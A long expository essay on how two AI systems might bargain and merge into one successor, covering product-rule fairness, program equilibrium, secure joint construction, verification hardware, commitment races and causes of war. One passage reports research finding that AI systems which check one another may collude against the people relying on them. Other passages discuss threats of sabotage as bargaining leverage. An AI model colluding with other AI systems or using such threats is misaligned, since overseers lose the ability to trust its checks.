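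Suppose the first person wins the health. If the group now multiplies their current utilities, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24 and giving all the money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30, so the group breaks its promise to the winner. A group that remembers the toss also counts the case in which the second person won, where the first person would have had 2 and the second 12. It averages each person's utility in that case with what they get now, then multiplies the two averages. The plan scores 7 × 7 = 49 and giving the loser all the money scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so the group keeps its promise.

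Epstein and Segal also proved a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem. They keep expected utility for individuals and a Pareto condition, but replace independence for the group with two other conditions. First, if the group is indifferent between two plans, a 30% chance of one and a 70% chance of the other must be as good as the reverse, and the same holds for any other percentages. Second, if some members prefer one of these plans and some prefer the other, an even chance of each must be better than either plan alone. Given continuity, the group's goal must then be a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. The product of two expected utilities is quadratic, so Garrabrant's rule fits the theorem when two people have equal influence.

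They partly agree with Harsanyi about nature's lottery. Nobody thinks it would be fairer to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, and they suggest this is because nature's draw has already given everyone a chance. They think natural and artificial lotteries are equally good, but that having a lottery of some kind has value. The survey of metals in the paperclip case likewise gave each founder a chance without a coin toss.

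### Putting the lost chance into the outcome

The best-known defence of independence is that apparent counterexamples describe the outcomes incompletely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat, no utilities fit her preferences. If "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" are different outcomes, she can give the first a higher utility and maximise expected utility.

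The same method works for the couple. "Atlanta after a good chance of California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" become different outcomes. One of Garrabrant's readers proposed a utility function for the couple that depends on whether Bob gets the offer, and argued that this is a more natural way to combine two people than giving up the axiom.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this makes the axiom empty, because a sufficiently detailed description can excuse any behaviour. The textbook accepts that no behaviour alone contradicts the rule of maximising expected utility, but replies that we can often test the rule together with other evidence about what an agent wants. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win.

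According to the textbook, the more serious problem is for the method of measuring utilities by lotteries. To measure the mother's utilities, we would ask how she ranks a lottery between "Ben gets the treat without a lottery" and "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery", but no such lottery is possible. Bradley and Stefánsson also accept that we need to describe outcomes carefully, but say this doesn't settle whether any description can respect the judgement about the coin without leading to contradictions.

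Redescribing the outcomes restores independence for the couple, but it creates another problem for a merger. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about where they live. Each is then indifferent between Atlanta after a good chance of California and Atlanta without one, and likewise for Boston. But the couple ranks Atlanta above Boston in one situation and below it in the other, so it must distinguish between outcomes that Alice and Bob each consider equally good. This violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition, so the couple's utility is no longer a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's.

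The difficulty disappears if Alice and Bob themselves care about fair chances. Bradley and Stefánsson explore the idea that people value chances for their own sake, so that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. They find that this theory does best, and that most rival theories of risk account for the judgement about the coin only with special assumptions. An AI that wants only paperclips does not value chances for their own sake, so this explanation would not apply to it.

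### Compensation

Another of Garrabrant's readers objected that both Alice and Bob would do better if Bob compensated Alice. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one, perhaps by paying her. In the direct choice, if they move to Boston and Bob transfers 0.1, each gets 0.4. The lottery with a one-third chance of Atlanta also gives each an expected 0.4, so compensation is no better here.

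With slightly different numbers, compensation is better for both of them than a lottery. If Boston were worth 0.6 to Bob, the geometric rule would choose a one-quarter chance of Atlanta, which would give Alice 0.375 and Bob 0.50. If they moved to Boston and Bob transferred 0.09 to Alice, she would get 0.39 and he would get 0.51. Both would do better because the lottery sometimes sends them to Atlanta, where their combined value is lower.

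Garrabrant agreed that a couple able to transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate each other. He chose the example of where to spend a lifetime because there may be no adequate compensation for the partner who loses out. Founders that can use any amount of metal or energy will often be able to compensate each other. The paperclip and staple founders can't, because neither places any value on getting less than 60% of the universe.

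### Does a couple have preferences?

Garrabrant also told this reader that he was describing the preferences of the couple, not those of Alice or Bob. He asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks a single person may also have to be fair to several competing desires.

The reader answered that a group's decision rule doesn't behave like a preference. Groups often have good reasons to use procedures that no rational individual would follow, for example because members hide information or a better procedure takes too long. But we should call these procedures decision rules or institutions, because if we call them a new kind of rationality, people may conclude that they refute the old kind. Harsanyi had already shown that only a weighted sum gives a group preferences like an individual's, and the product rule has older names, such as proportional fairness.

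The distinction makes sense for a marriage, where two people remain and the rule describes how they settle disputes. It's harder to maintain for a full merger, because the successor is one machine. If it pays to have a coin tossed, it prefers the toss in the same sense that Ann prefers one fruit to another. But the reader is right that the product rule needs a different defence from the rules for an individual, because Alice and Bob may need to violate independence to reach an agreement, while Ann gains nothing by violating it.

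### A fair rule that leaves both worse off

The geometric rule can also harm the people it is meant to treat fairly. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations the couple will face. In both, they can take a safe option that gives each of them 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the other option gives Alice 0.8 and Bob 0.25. If it lands tails, the other option gives Alice 0.25 and Bob 0.8.

A couple that applies the geometric rule after the toss compares 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. It chooses the safe option in both situations, so Alice and Bob each expect 0.5. Each choice looks fair when the couple makes it, but both partners would expect more, 0.525, if the couple took the uneven option both times.

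The agent that multiplies utilities first satisfies independence, but it does no better, because it can make a single choice that is worse for both Alice and Bob. If it has to decide before the toss whether to take the safe option or gamble on the uneven ones, it compares 0.25 with 0.20 and takes the safe option, although both would prefer the gamble.

A couple that applies the geometric rule before the toss, and keeps to the result, takes the uneven option whichever way the coin lands. After heads, it knowingly gives Alice 0.8 and Bob 0.25 when it could have given them 0.5 each. Philosophers who think we should give priority to the worse off find this hard to accept, because the coin has landed and the other situation can no longer arise. They also ask how far back the group should look, since if the last toss counts, perhaps every earlier accident should too, back to the beginning of time.

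The natural starting point for founders is the moment they agree to merge, but the result then depends on when that is. If Alice and Bob merge before they hear about the job, they will go to Atlanta if the offer fails. If they merge after learning that it failed, they will choose Boston or a lottery between the cities. Bob would therefore rather wait for the employer's answer, because he loses nothing if they go to California and gains if the offer fails.

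### Choosing the weights fairly

A rational agent can sometimes carry out a fair bargain over policies. Abram Demski's essay *Geometric UDT* (2025) applies the product rule to an AI that is unsure what humans value, and the result is an expected utility maximiser.

In Demski's example, humans value either puppies or rainbows, and the AI initially gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It will learn the truth soon after it starts. Whichever they value, humans want it equally in the actual world and in the world where their values turned out differently. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 to puppy lovers, and filling one with rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow lovers. If the AI follows UDT, it compares complete policies:

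- Always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100.
- Always making puppies has an expected value of 0.5 × 180 = 90.
- Making whatever humans turn out to value has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95.

The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies. Demski suggests treating the two possibilities as parties to a bargain. If they fail to agree, the AI acts on what it learns. If they agree, it chooses the policy with the largest product of their gains over that default. Here neither possibility can gain unless the other loses, so the AI makes what humans value.

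The resulting policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls the fair prior. In this example, that prior gives puppies a probability of about 0.526. All three policies then score 94.7, so the AI needs a tie-breaking rule, as on the flat frontier in the paperclip case. One reader still thought always making rainbows was right, since the two worlds matter equally under both possibilities and rainbows are easier to make.

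Demski notes a weakness that would also affect a merger of many founders. If two parties want exactly opposite things, no plan can make both better off, so the product of the gains is always zero. Under this rule, even a plan that helps everyone else and leaves those two as they were scores no better than doing nothing.

### Is the irrational successor defective?

The same reasoning applies to the couple. An ordinary maximiser whose weight on Alice is between 0.50 and 0.73 would plan to choose California if possible and Atlanta otherwise. If Alice and Bob had to merge before hearing from the employer, they could agree on a weight of 0.6 and build a rational successor, which would carry out their plan without treating past plans as binding. In the direct choice, they would need equal weights and a coin toss. A different rational successor suits each case, and Alice and Bob violate independence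 only because the weights they choose depend on their options.

If a successor reapplies the geometric rule after every piece of news, a trader can take its money, and it can make a series of choices that leaves both founders worse off. It avoids both problems if it uses the rule once to choose a complete policy and then keeps to it. But then it acts like a maximiser with fixed weights, except where it needs a coin to choose between equally good plans. Founders who can foresee the successor's decisions therefore gain little by making it irrational, because they can apply the geometric rule themselves when they bargain over the weights.

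Dai's call for a broader definition of rationality is more persuasive when applied to the founders as a pair. They may need a lottery because each can refuse a deal that gives it nothing. This reason holds even for founders who want only paperclips or staples and so would not share Diamond's view that a fair chance is valuable in itself.

The successor might need a different standard for opportunities that the founders never considered. If a chance to move to California suddenly arose, a successor with fixed weights would treat it as good luck for Bob and not compensate Alice, while one using the geometric rule would favour Alice elsewhere to make up for it. Founders who cannot guess which of them will be lucky may want that protection, but the successor would have to work out what they would have agreed in advance, as Garrabrant's couple does when the job disappears overnight.

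## The merger game: enforcing an agreement

The loser of a coin toss, or of a bet on a cake's colour, has a reason to break the deal. People and companies rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but two powerful AIs may have no court above them, so they would need another way to make a deal binding.

### Rebuilding a machine under observation

Tim Freeman suggested part of a solution on the SL4 mailing list. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a certain program. B can't simply inspect A, because an existing machine may have hidden parts. Freeman proposed this procedure:

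1. A and B jointly monitor the construction of a new machine, and both check that it runs the program in question.
2. A gives the new machine all its resources and shuts down.

B then knows which program controls A's former resources, so it no longer matters what A was running before. The procedure needs the consent of both agents, since A has to agree to its own replacement and B has to watch.

In 2009 Dai pointed out that this procedure becomes a merger if B also hands over its resources and shuts down, and the new machine runs a program that A and B have both agreed on. Dai named the technology secure joint construction. In July 2008 Dai had already expected the founders to check the successor while they built it, and secure joint construction lets them do this without a trusted third party.

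By 2009 Dai had also changed his mind about how to choose the successor's program. He had first proposed averaging the founders' priors and utility functions, which is a form of Bayesian aggregation. But averaging doesn't ensure that both founders gain by building the successor, and in the paperclip and safe examples at least one founder refuses. Dai therefore turned to cooperative game theory, which looks for agreements that give every party enough reason to join.

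Cooperative game theory assumes that the parties can make binding agreements. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) traces this approach to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who assumed that players would find a way to cooperate. The paper notes that this assumption needs a justification. Secure joint construction would provide one for AIs, but it would not help them decide what to agree on. Dai said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

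### Two games

Readers of Dai's 2009 proposal formalized it. They started from an arbitrary base game, in which two founders each choose a move and their payoffs depend on both moves, and compared two ways of adding commitments to that game.

In the merger game, each founder submits a joint plan and a fallback strategy. The joint plan specifies a move for each founder. If the two joint plans are identical, a joint machine carries them out. Otherwise, each founder plays its own fallback.

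In the program game, each founder submits a program. Each program reads the text of the other and then chooses a move. Every program must eventually stop, whatever it reads.

A pair of submissions is an equilibrium if neither founder can do better by changing its own submission while the other's stays the same. Dai conjectured that founders can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's programs. Slepnev and a reader who signed as Benja worked out a proof using each founder's security value, the most that founder can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

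### A Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the base game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the first founder's given first:

| | Second founder cooperates | Second founder defects |
|---|---|---|
| First founder cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First founder defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without enforcement, each founder does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. This is also each founder's security value, because a founder that defects gets at least 1, and the other can hold it to 1 by defecting too.

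In the merger game, both founders can submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". Each then gets 2. A founder that submits a different plan faces a defector and gets at most 1. A founder that changes only its fallback still gets 2, because the plans still match. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

The same method also enforces deals that are much less equal. Suppose that under the plan both founders cooperate with probability 0.6, and otherwise the first defects while the second cooperates. The first founder expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and the second expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the draw selects the unequal outcome, the second founder gets 0 and would like to defect, but the joint machine now makes the second founder's move. Before the draw, the second founder's only alternative is to submit a different plan, which would bring it at most 1. So this plan is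 an equilibrium too.

The founders can enforce every deal on the Pareto frontier between (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5), including (2, 2). They can even enforce mutual defection. They still have to bargain over which deal to choose, because if each insists on a different plan, both fall back on defecting and get 1.

### Why both games allow the same deals

In both games, the founders can enforce exactly the plans that give each of them at least its security value. The proof has three steps.

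First, no equilibrium gives a founder less than its security value. In the program game, the founder could switch to a program that ignores the other founder's program and plays its safest strategy. In the merger game, it could submit a plan that differs from the other founder's, with its safest strategy as the fallback.

Second, the merger game can enforce any plan that gives both founders at least their security values. Both submit the plan, and each chooses the fallback that holds the other to the lowest possible payoff. A founder that submits a different plan gets at most that payoff.

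We still have to check that this payoff is no higher than the founder's security value, because a founder that deviates already knows which fallback it will face, and this could be an advantage. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses first and can't randomise always loses to one who replies, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the time whatever the other does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the advantage of replying disappears in every finite two-player game once players can randomise. The lowest payoff one founder can hold the other to is then the other's security value.

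Third, the program game can enforce the same plan. Each founder submits the same program, which plays its founder's part of the plan if the other program is identical and otherwise holds the other founder to its security value. The program's text contains both founders' parts, and each copy runs with a label for the founder it represents. Any founder that submits a different program gets at most its security value.

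These steps cover plans in which the founders make fixed moves or randomise separately. Some deals require a correlated strategy, in which both founders' moves depend on the same random draw.

Kalai and colleagues give an example with two firms that can enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that enter together earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If a single fair coin decides which firm enters, each expects 5. If each firm randomizes independently, sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does, and the highest equal payoff they can expect is about 2.8 each, when each enters with probability 5/9. The Prisoner's Dilemma above doesn't have this problem, because the first founder can defect 40% of the time without a shared random draw. But the toss between paperclips and staples is a correlated strategy, since both founders must act on the same coin toss.

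Correlated strategies are easy to add to the merger game, because the joint plan can list the probabilities and the machine can make the draw. The program game has no common machine, so Benja suggested that each founder add a random number to its program. Each of the two firms would pick 0 or 1 at random and write it after the shared text. Each copy would check that the rest of the other program matched its own and then add the two numbers. The first firm would enter if the sum was even, and the second if it was odd.

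If one firm picks its number at random, the other can't change the odds, and changing anything else in the program triggers the punishment. A larger range of numbers allows other odds. Dai noted that the founders have to submit their programs at the same time, since a firm that saw the other's number first could pick a winning number. The sealed numbers described for the paperclip toss would prevent this.

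### Threats below the no-deal outcome

A founder's security value can be lower than its disagreement point. In the paperclip case, each founder expects a 0.30 chance of success from war. Suppose the paperclip founder could devote everything to sabotage. The staple founder would then have a 0.10 chance of success, and the paperclip founder would have none. If the paperclip founder's fallback is sabotage, the merger game has an equilibrium in which the staple founder gets a 0.11 chance of success and the paperclip founder gets about 0.79.

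The paperclip founder loses nothing by threatening sabotage if the threat works, but if it fails, sabotage is worse for the paperclip founder than an ordinary war. The staple founder therefore has reason to believe the threat only if the paperclip founder has already committed itself to the fallback, as the rules of the merger game assume.

### Program equilibrium

The program game is older than the discussion of AI mergers. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such solutions "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). He relied on a computer's ability to treat a program both as instructions to run and as a file to compare with other files.

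Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that almost any reasonable payoff can occur in equilibrium. He showed that, for any number of players, program equilibria can produce every combination of payoffs the players could reach by randomising separately, provided each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it to. His programs don't share a random draw, so the two firms in the market example could get about 2.8 each but not 5.

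Kalai and colleagues closed this gap for two players. In their model, each player submits a code for a correlated strategy, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback. The two numbers together determine the random draw. This model is almost the same as the merger game with Benja's numbers added. Players may also decline to commit and play the base game as usual, just as a founder may decline to merge.

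They also showed why commitments should depend on each other's rules rather than final moves. Suppose two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If each advertisement instead specifies its shop's price for every possible advertisement by the other shop, the prices are always well defined.

Programs that try to predict each other face the same danger, since each may wait for the other forever. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) allowed programs to perform any computation but reduced a player's payoff for every step its program took. He still obtained a folk theorem for correlated strategies. It covers payoffs down to each player's pure minimax, the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to without randomising.

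*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld observed that two such programs will fail to cooperate if one contains an extra space. Researchers have tried two ways to avoid this problem.

One is to use proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they are allowed to search for long enough proofs. This is because if the statement "both copies cooperate" has a short enough proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this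 statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, and the result for the two copies follows from a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind with the proof checker Lean.

The other way is for each program to simulate its opponent. In a simple design, a program cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, notes that this fails with three players. Each run then starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows without limit. Even with two players,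 the method can't enforce everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

Founders who negotiate a merger can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on the exact text of one program, which Oesterheld says players can sometimes do. Proofs and simulations matter more for agents that have to cooperate without talking first.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as which family of AI models the opponent belongs to. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common over time. They consider such cooperation dangerous when AI systems are supposed to check one another, because the systems may collude against the people relying on them.

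### Who hands over first

In the merger game, matching plans bind the founders at once. In practice, the founders would first build the successor and then have to hand over their factories, computers and weapons. If one hands over its resources first, the other may keep its own and attack.

Dai proposed programming the successor to handle this case. If only one founder transfers its resources, the successor acts exactly as that founder would have alone. It carries out the joint plan only if both founders transfer theirs.

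Suppose the first founder in the Prisoner's Dilemma hands its resources to the successor and the second doesn't. The successor then defects on the first founder's behalf, and both founders get 1, as they would have without a merger. If the second founder also hands over its resources, both get 2. The first founder therefore risks nothing by going first, and the second gains by following. In the paperclip case, a founder that goes first still has its 0.30 chance of winning a war if the other refuses. Once both have handed over their resources, the successor can toss the coin.

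This works only if the successor can tell whether a transfer is complete. Suppose the staple founder hands over most of its factories but hides a few, along with some machines that remain loyal to it. The successor counts this as a complete transfer and tosses the coin. If paperclips win, the staple founder can use what it hid to start a war. One of Dai's readers objected that each founder would need to be able to observe that the other had irrevocably given up its power, including its power over everything loyal to it. Secure joint construction doesn't make this possible, because it proves only what the successor runs.

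Some assets, such as rights and duties towards outsiders, are also hard to transfer. Another suggestion was for the founders to hand over their resources visibly and in small instalments, so that a founder that is cheated loses only one instalment. But if the founders could transfer a small part without any risk, they could transfer everything at once the same way.

Slepnev imagined a similar process, in which the founders build the successor in a place they both monitor, gradually give it everything and then shut down. A critic replied that one founder might fail to shut down at the agreed moment. This matters less if the transfer is complete, since a founder without resources can do little harm. Slepnev thought AIs could design the process so that any deviation would help the other side.

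### Are the founders one agent already?

Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, questioned whether we gain anything by describing a merger as a change from two agents to one. He argued that two interacting AIs already form a single process distributed over two machines, and that after a merger the process runs on one machine.

Dai replied that if two humans programmed a robot together and handed it everything they owned before they died, few would say the humans had already been a single agent. Nesov answered that one AI might do whatever the other asked, and that an agreement between two AIs might still be a bad choice for them. To tell whether it was a bad choice, we would need a formal model of what they want, which would bring back the problem of bargaining.

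Nesov is right that we can describe any two agents as one process, but merging changes what the founders can commit to, however we describe them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each founder gets a payoff of 1 before the merger and can get 2 afterwards.

The objection fits better with Dai's claim that a merger and an exchange of programs are equivalent. If both founders adopt the same decision procedure but keep running on separate machines, we can regard them as one distributed successor. Dai preferred to imagine a single machine because this lets us ignore how its parts recognise each other and stay in agreement. Founders light years apart might have to use the distributed version, since a single machine could not control distant resources without long delays.

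### Checking what a machine runs

Dai acknowledged that he was assuming the necessary technology. Engineers have since developed partial versions of it, mainly so that companies and governments can check how others use AI.

Some modern processors can provide remote attestation, which is evidence about the software they are running. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key. A remote observer can then check that the expected AI model is running and that nobody has altered the code. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs, so that others could trace those outputs to a specific set of model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

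Attestation of this kind requires trust in the company that designed and made the chip, which is a serious weakness when the two founders are rivals. If one of them made the processor, it could build in a way to sign false reports, and there may be no outside manufacturer that both trust. Freeman's procedure is meant to solve this by having both sides watch the construction, but they would then have to check the hardware as well as the program. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the mutual verification of hardware and code as part of designing secure enclosures for AI hardware.

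*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a way to stop a data centre's owner from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out through its external wires. The method doesn't depend on trusting the processors inside the data centre. Devices on every wire that connects it to the outside world would compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and send it to a secure facility for checking. Another device would block attempts to smuggle out information in the timing of signals or in small changes to the electrical signal.

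*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, describes a verification system that rival states could add to existing hardware. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

Founders may also want to verify facts about each other without revealing all their secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result. The other party can check that the right program ran on the right data. A founder could use this to prove some facts about itself before a deal, if the other founder had some way to know which data were genuine.

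These methods address parts of the problem, but most of them check what a machine has run or what has left a building. Founders would need to know what the successor will do after they have given up the power to correct it. Predicting this is much easier for the short programs in these games than for a neural network whose goals nobody can read from its weights.

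## Two demands for 60 percent: failed bargaining

Founders that can enforce almost any deal still have to agree on one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes how two AIs can fail to agree because they are good at making commitments. Each AI can lock its own successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in their demands, which add up to 120%, before either sees that the other has done the same.

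The Center gives no payoffs, so suppose that the whole resource is worth 1 to each founder and that war would leave each with 0.3. If neither locks in a demand for 60%, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, the other accepts the remaining 40%, which is better than war.

| | Second founder waits | Second founder locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| First founder waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
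| First founder locks in 60% | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a game of Chicken. A founder that locks in its demand first, and can show this to the other in time, gets 0.6. Even a founder that may be too late can find it rational to lock in. If it thinks the other will lock in with probability q, it expects 0.6 − 0.3q from locking in and 0.5 − 0.1q from waiting, so locking in is better whenever q is below 0.5. Suppose both founders put q at 0.2. Each expects 0.54 from locking in and 0.48 from waiting, so both lock in and both get 0.3.

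The founders could still fight even if their beliefs were correct. The game has an equilibrium in which each locks in with probability 0.5, so they fight a quarter of the time and each expects a payoff of only 0.45.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which agents want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The post considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and so do not care whether someone's past malice created the choice they face. Such an agent gives in to a founder that has already locked in 60%, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. Committing first is therefore profitable, and a founder in a hurry may commit before it knows much about its opponent.

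Each founder could try to avoid a clash by adding an escape clause, demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But a founder known to back down would get 0.4 whenever its opponent locked in a demand without such a clause. The Center points out that each founder may therefore prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would give the founders time to notice a clash, though they might then race over who has to withdraw.

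The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Nash's solution and the value of threats

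The founders would have no reason to race if they had already accepted a rule for dividing the gains, such as the Nash bargaining solution from the paperclip case. In 1950 John Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- The chosen plan is Pareto-optimal.
- Parties in symmetrical positions gain equally.
- Rescaling a party's utilities does not change the plan.
- Removing options that the rule would not have picked does not change the plan either.

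Let x be the first founder's share, and let d₁ and d₂ be what war is worth to the first and second founders. The product of their gains, (x − d₁)(1 − x − d₂), is largest when x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Each founder then gets what war is worth to it plus half of what they together save by not fighting. If war is worth 0.3 to each, they save 0.4 together and each gets 0.5.

Now suppose the first founder acquires weapons that would make war worth 0.4 to itself and 0.1 to the second. They save 0.5 by not fighting and split it equally, so the first founder gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the second gets 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35.

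The split depends only on the difference between the two war payoffs, so a founder can gain by threatening an action that would hurt both of them. If the first founder can credibly threaten sabotage that would leave it with 0.2 and the other with nothing, its share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In Nash's 1953 extension of the theory, the parties first choose their threats, which they must carry out if they fail to agree, and then bargain.

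Threats can be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. The weapons in the example raise the first founder's share by 0.15, so it would spend almost that much on them. If the second founder then buys the same weapons, they split the resource evenly again and both have lost what they spent.

### Would rational founders ever fight?

Slepnev argued that sufficiently rational AIs would merge immediately, without an arms race or a war. If war would destroy some of their resources, they can merge and share what they save. In his view, the founders' bargain would already reflect the weapons each could build and the damage a war would do, so neither would need to build the weapons. For example, if a paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other AI values, the merged AI would give paperclips more weight.

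This argument is partly a matter of definition, since Slepnev would not call agents rational if they predictably got less than they could have. He still regarded bargaining as the hard part but expected AIs to manage it.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the same observation about states. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or fight over it. War costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B fractions c₁ and c₂ of the prize, both prefer any peaceful split that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

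Such a range always exists under three assumptions: the states know that there is one true probability of victory, neither likes risk, and they can divide the stakes in any proportion. A good explanation of war must therefore show why two states cannot find or keep a deal in this range. Fearon found two convincing explanations, private information and commitment problems. He considered a third, indivisible stakes, logically possible but less plausible.

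### What the founders hide from each other

Like the paperclip and staple founders, two states that are both optimistic about winning a war may find no deal that both will accept. If each puts its chance of winning at 75%, each insists on at least $55 of the $100.

Fearon follows Harsanyi in assuming that rational agents with the same information have the same beliefs, so rational states can disagree about their chances only if each knows something the other does not. The founders in the safe example are an exception, because their priors differ. States could settle the disagreement by talking, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and disclosing a plan of attack may ruin it. One of Fearon's examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians thought little of Japan's army, and a historian he quotes suspects this was partly because of Japanese secrecy.

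A founder may also be unsure how willing the other is to fight. Suppose the first founder makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and war is worth 0.3 to it. The second founder is either weak, in which case war is worth 0.3 to it, or strong, in which case war is worth 0.5. The first founder knows only that the chance of weakness is 0.8. A demand of just under 0.7 succeeds if the second founder is weak and leads to war if it is strong, so it is worth about 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A demand of just under 0.5 always succeeds but is worth only about 0.5. The first founder therefore demands nearly 0.7, and the founders go to war one time in five. A strong founder can't prevent this just by announcing its strength, because a weak founder would make the same claim.

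Slepnev proposed a conditional promise. If one founder claims to have a secret advantage, the other can build a successor that visibly contains a promise to give the claimant a larger share once a check confirms the claim. His critics replied that merely mentioning an advantage helps the other side counter it, and that proving the promise might require revealing one's own program. The secret advantage might even be a way to cheat on such promises.

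A verifiable successor can make disclosure less risky by examining both founders' secrets and revealing only the shares it decides on, but a weak founder could still show it dummy weapons.

A theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 shows that private information can prevent good deals even when nobody can break a promise. One party owns an object that another may want to buy. Each knows only its own value for the object, the two values are independent, and either could turn out to be higher. No trading procedure can then do all of the following:

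- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more
- give both parties a reason to take part and report truthfully
- balance the payments without money from outside.

For example, suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The procedure with the largest expected gains makes the trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. It therefore misses some worthwhile trades and achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

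The theorem already assumes that the procedure's rules are binding, so a successor that enforces them perfectly does not remove the obstacle. It would help if the successor could read the founders' values directly, or if the founders agreed to the procedure before they learned their own values. The theorem is about missed trades rather than wars, but Fearon cites it to suggest that private information does more damage when the range of acceptable deals is narrow.

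### Promises that states cannot keep

Fearon's second explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

States are in this position when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the resource is worth 1, war reduces each state's payoff by 0.2, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.75. Each state expects 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division of the resource gives both that much. Some divisions are better for both than an open war with even odds, but at least one state would always gain by breaking the agreement.

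A shift in power can cause a war too. Suppose a resource yields 1 util per period and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so permanent control of it is worth 10 utils. War reduces each state's payoff by 2 utils, and the winner keeps the resource permanently. A rising state would win with probability 0.3 today but 0.7 from the next period on.

The declining state expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from attacking now. If it waits, its rival will soon be able to demand 90% of the resource, because the remaining 10% will be worth as much to the declining state as fighting at its new odds. Even if the rising state gives up the whole first period's yield, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer an agreement that gave the declining state 60% forever, which would be worth 6 to it and 4 to its rival, compared with 5 and 1 from war. But the rising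 state would have no reason to keep the agreement once it was strong.

A successor that controls both founders' resources can keep to the 60–40 split forever. This removes both kinds of commitment problem, but only after the founders have handed everything over. Until then, a founder whose power is growing has reason to prolong the talks, and the other has reason to attack before the talks end.

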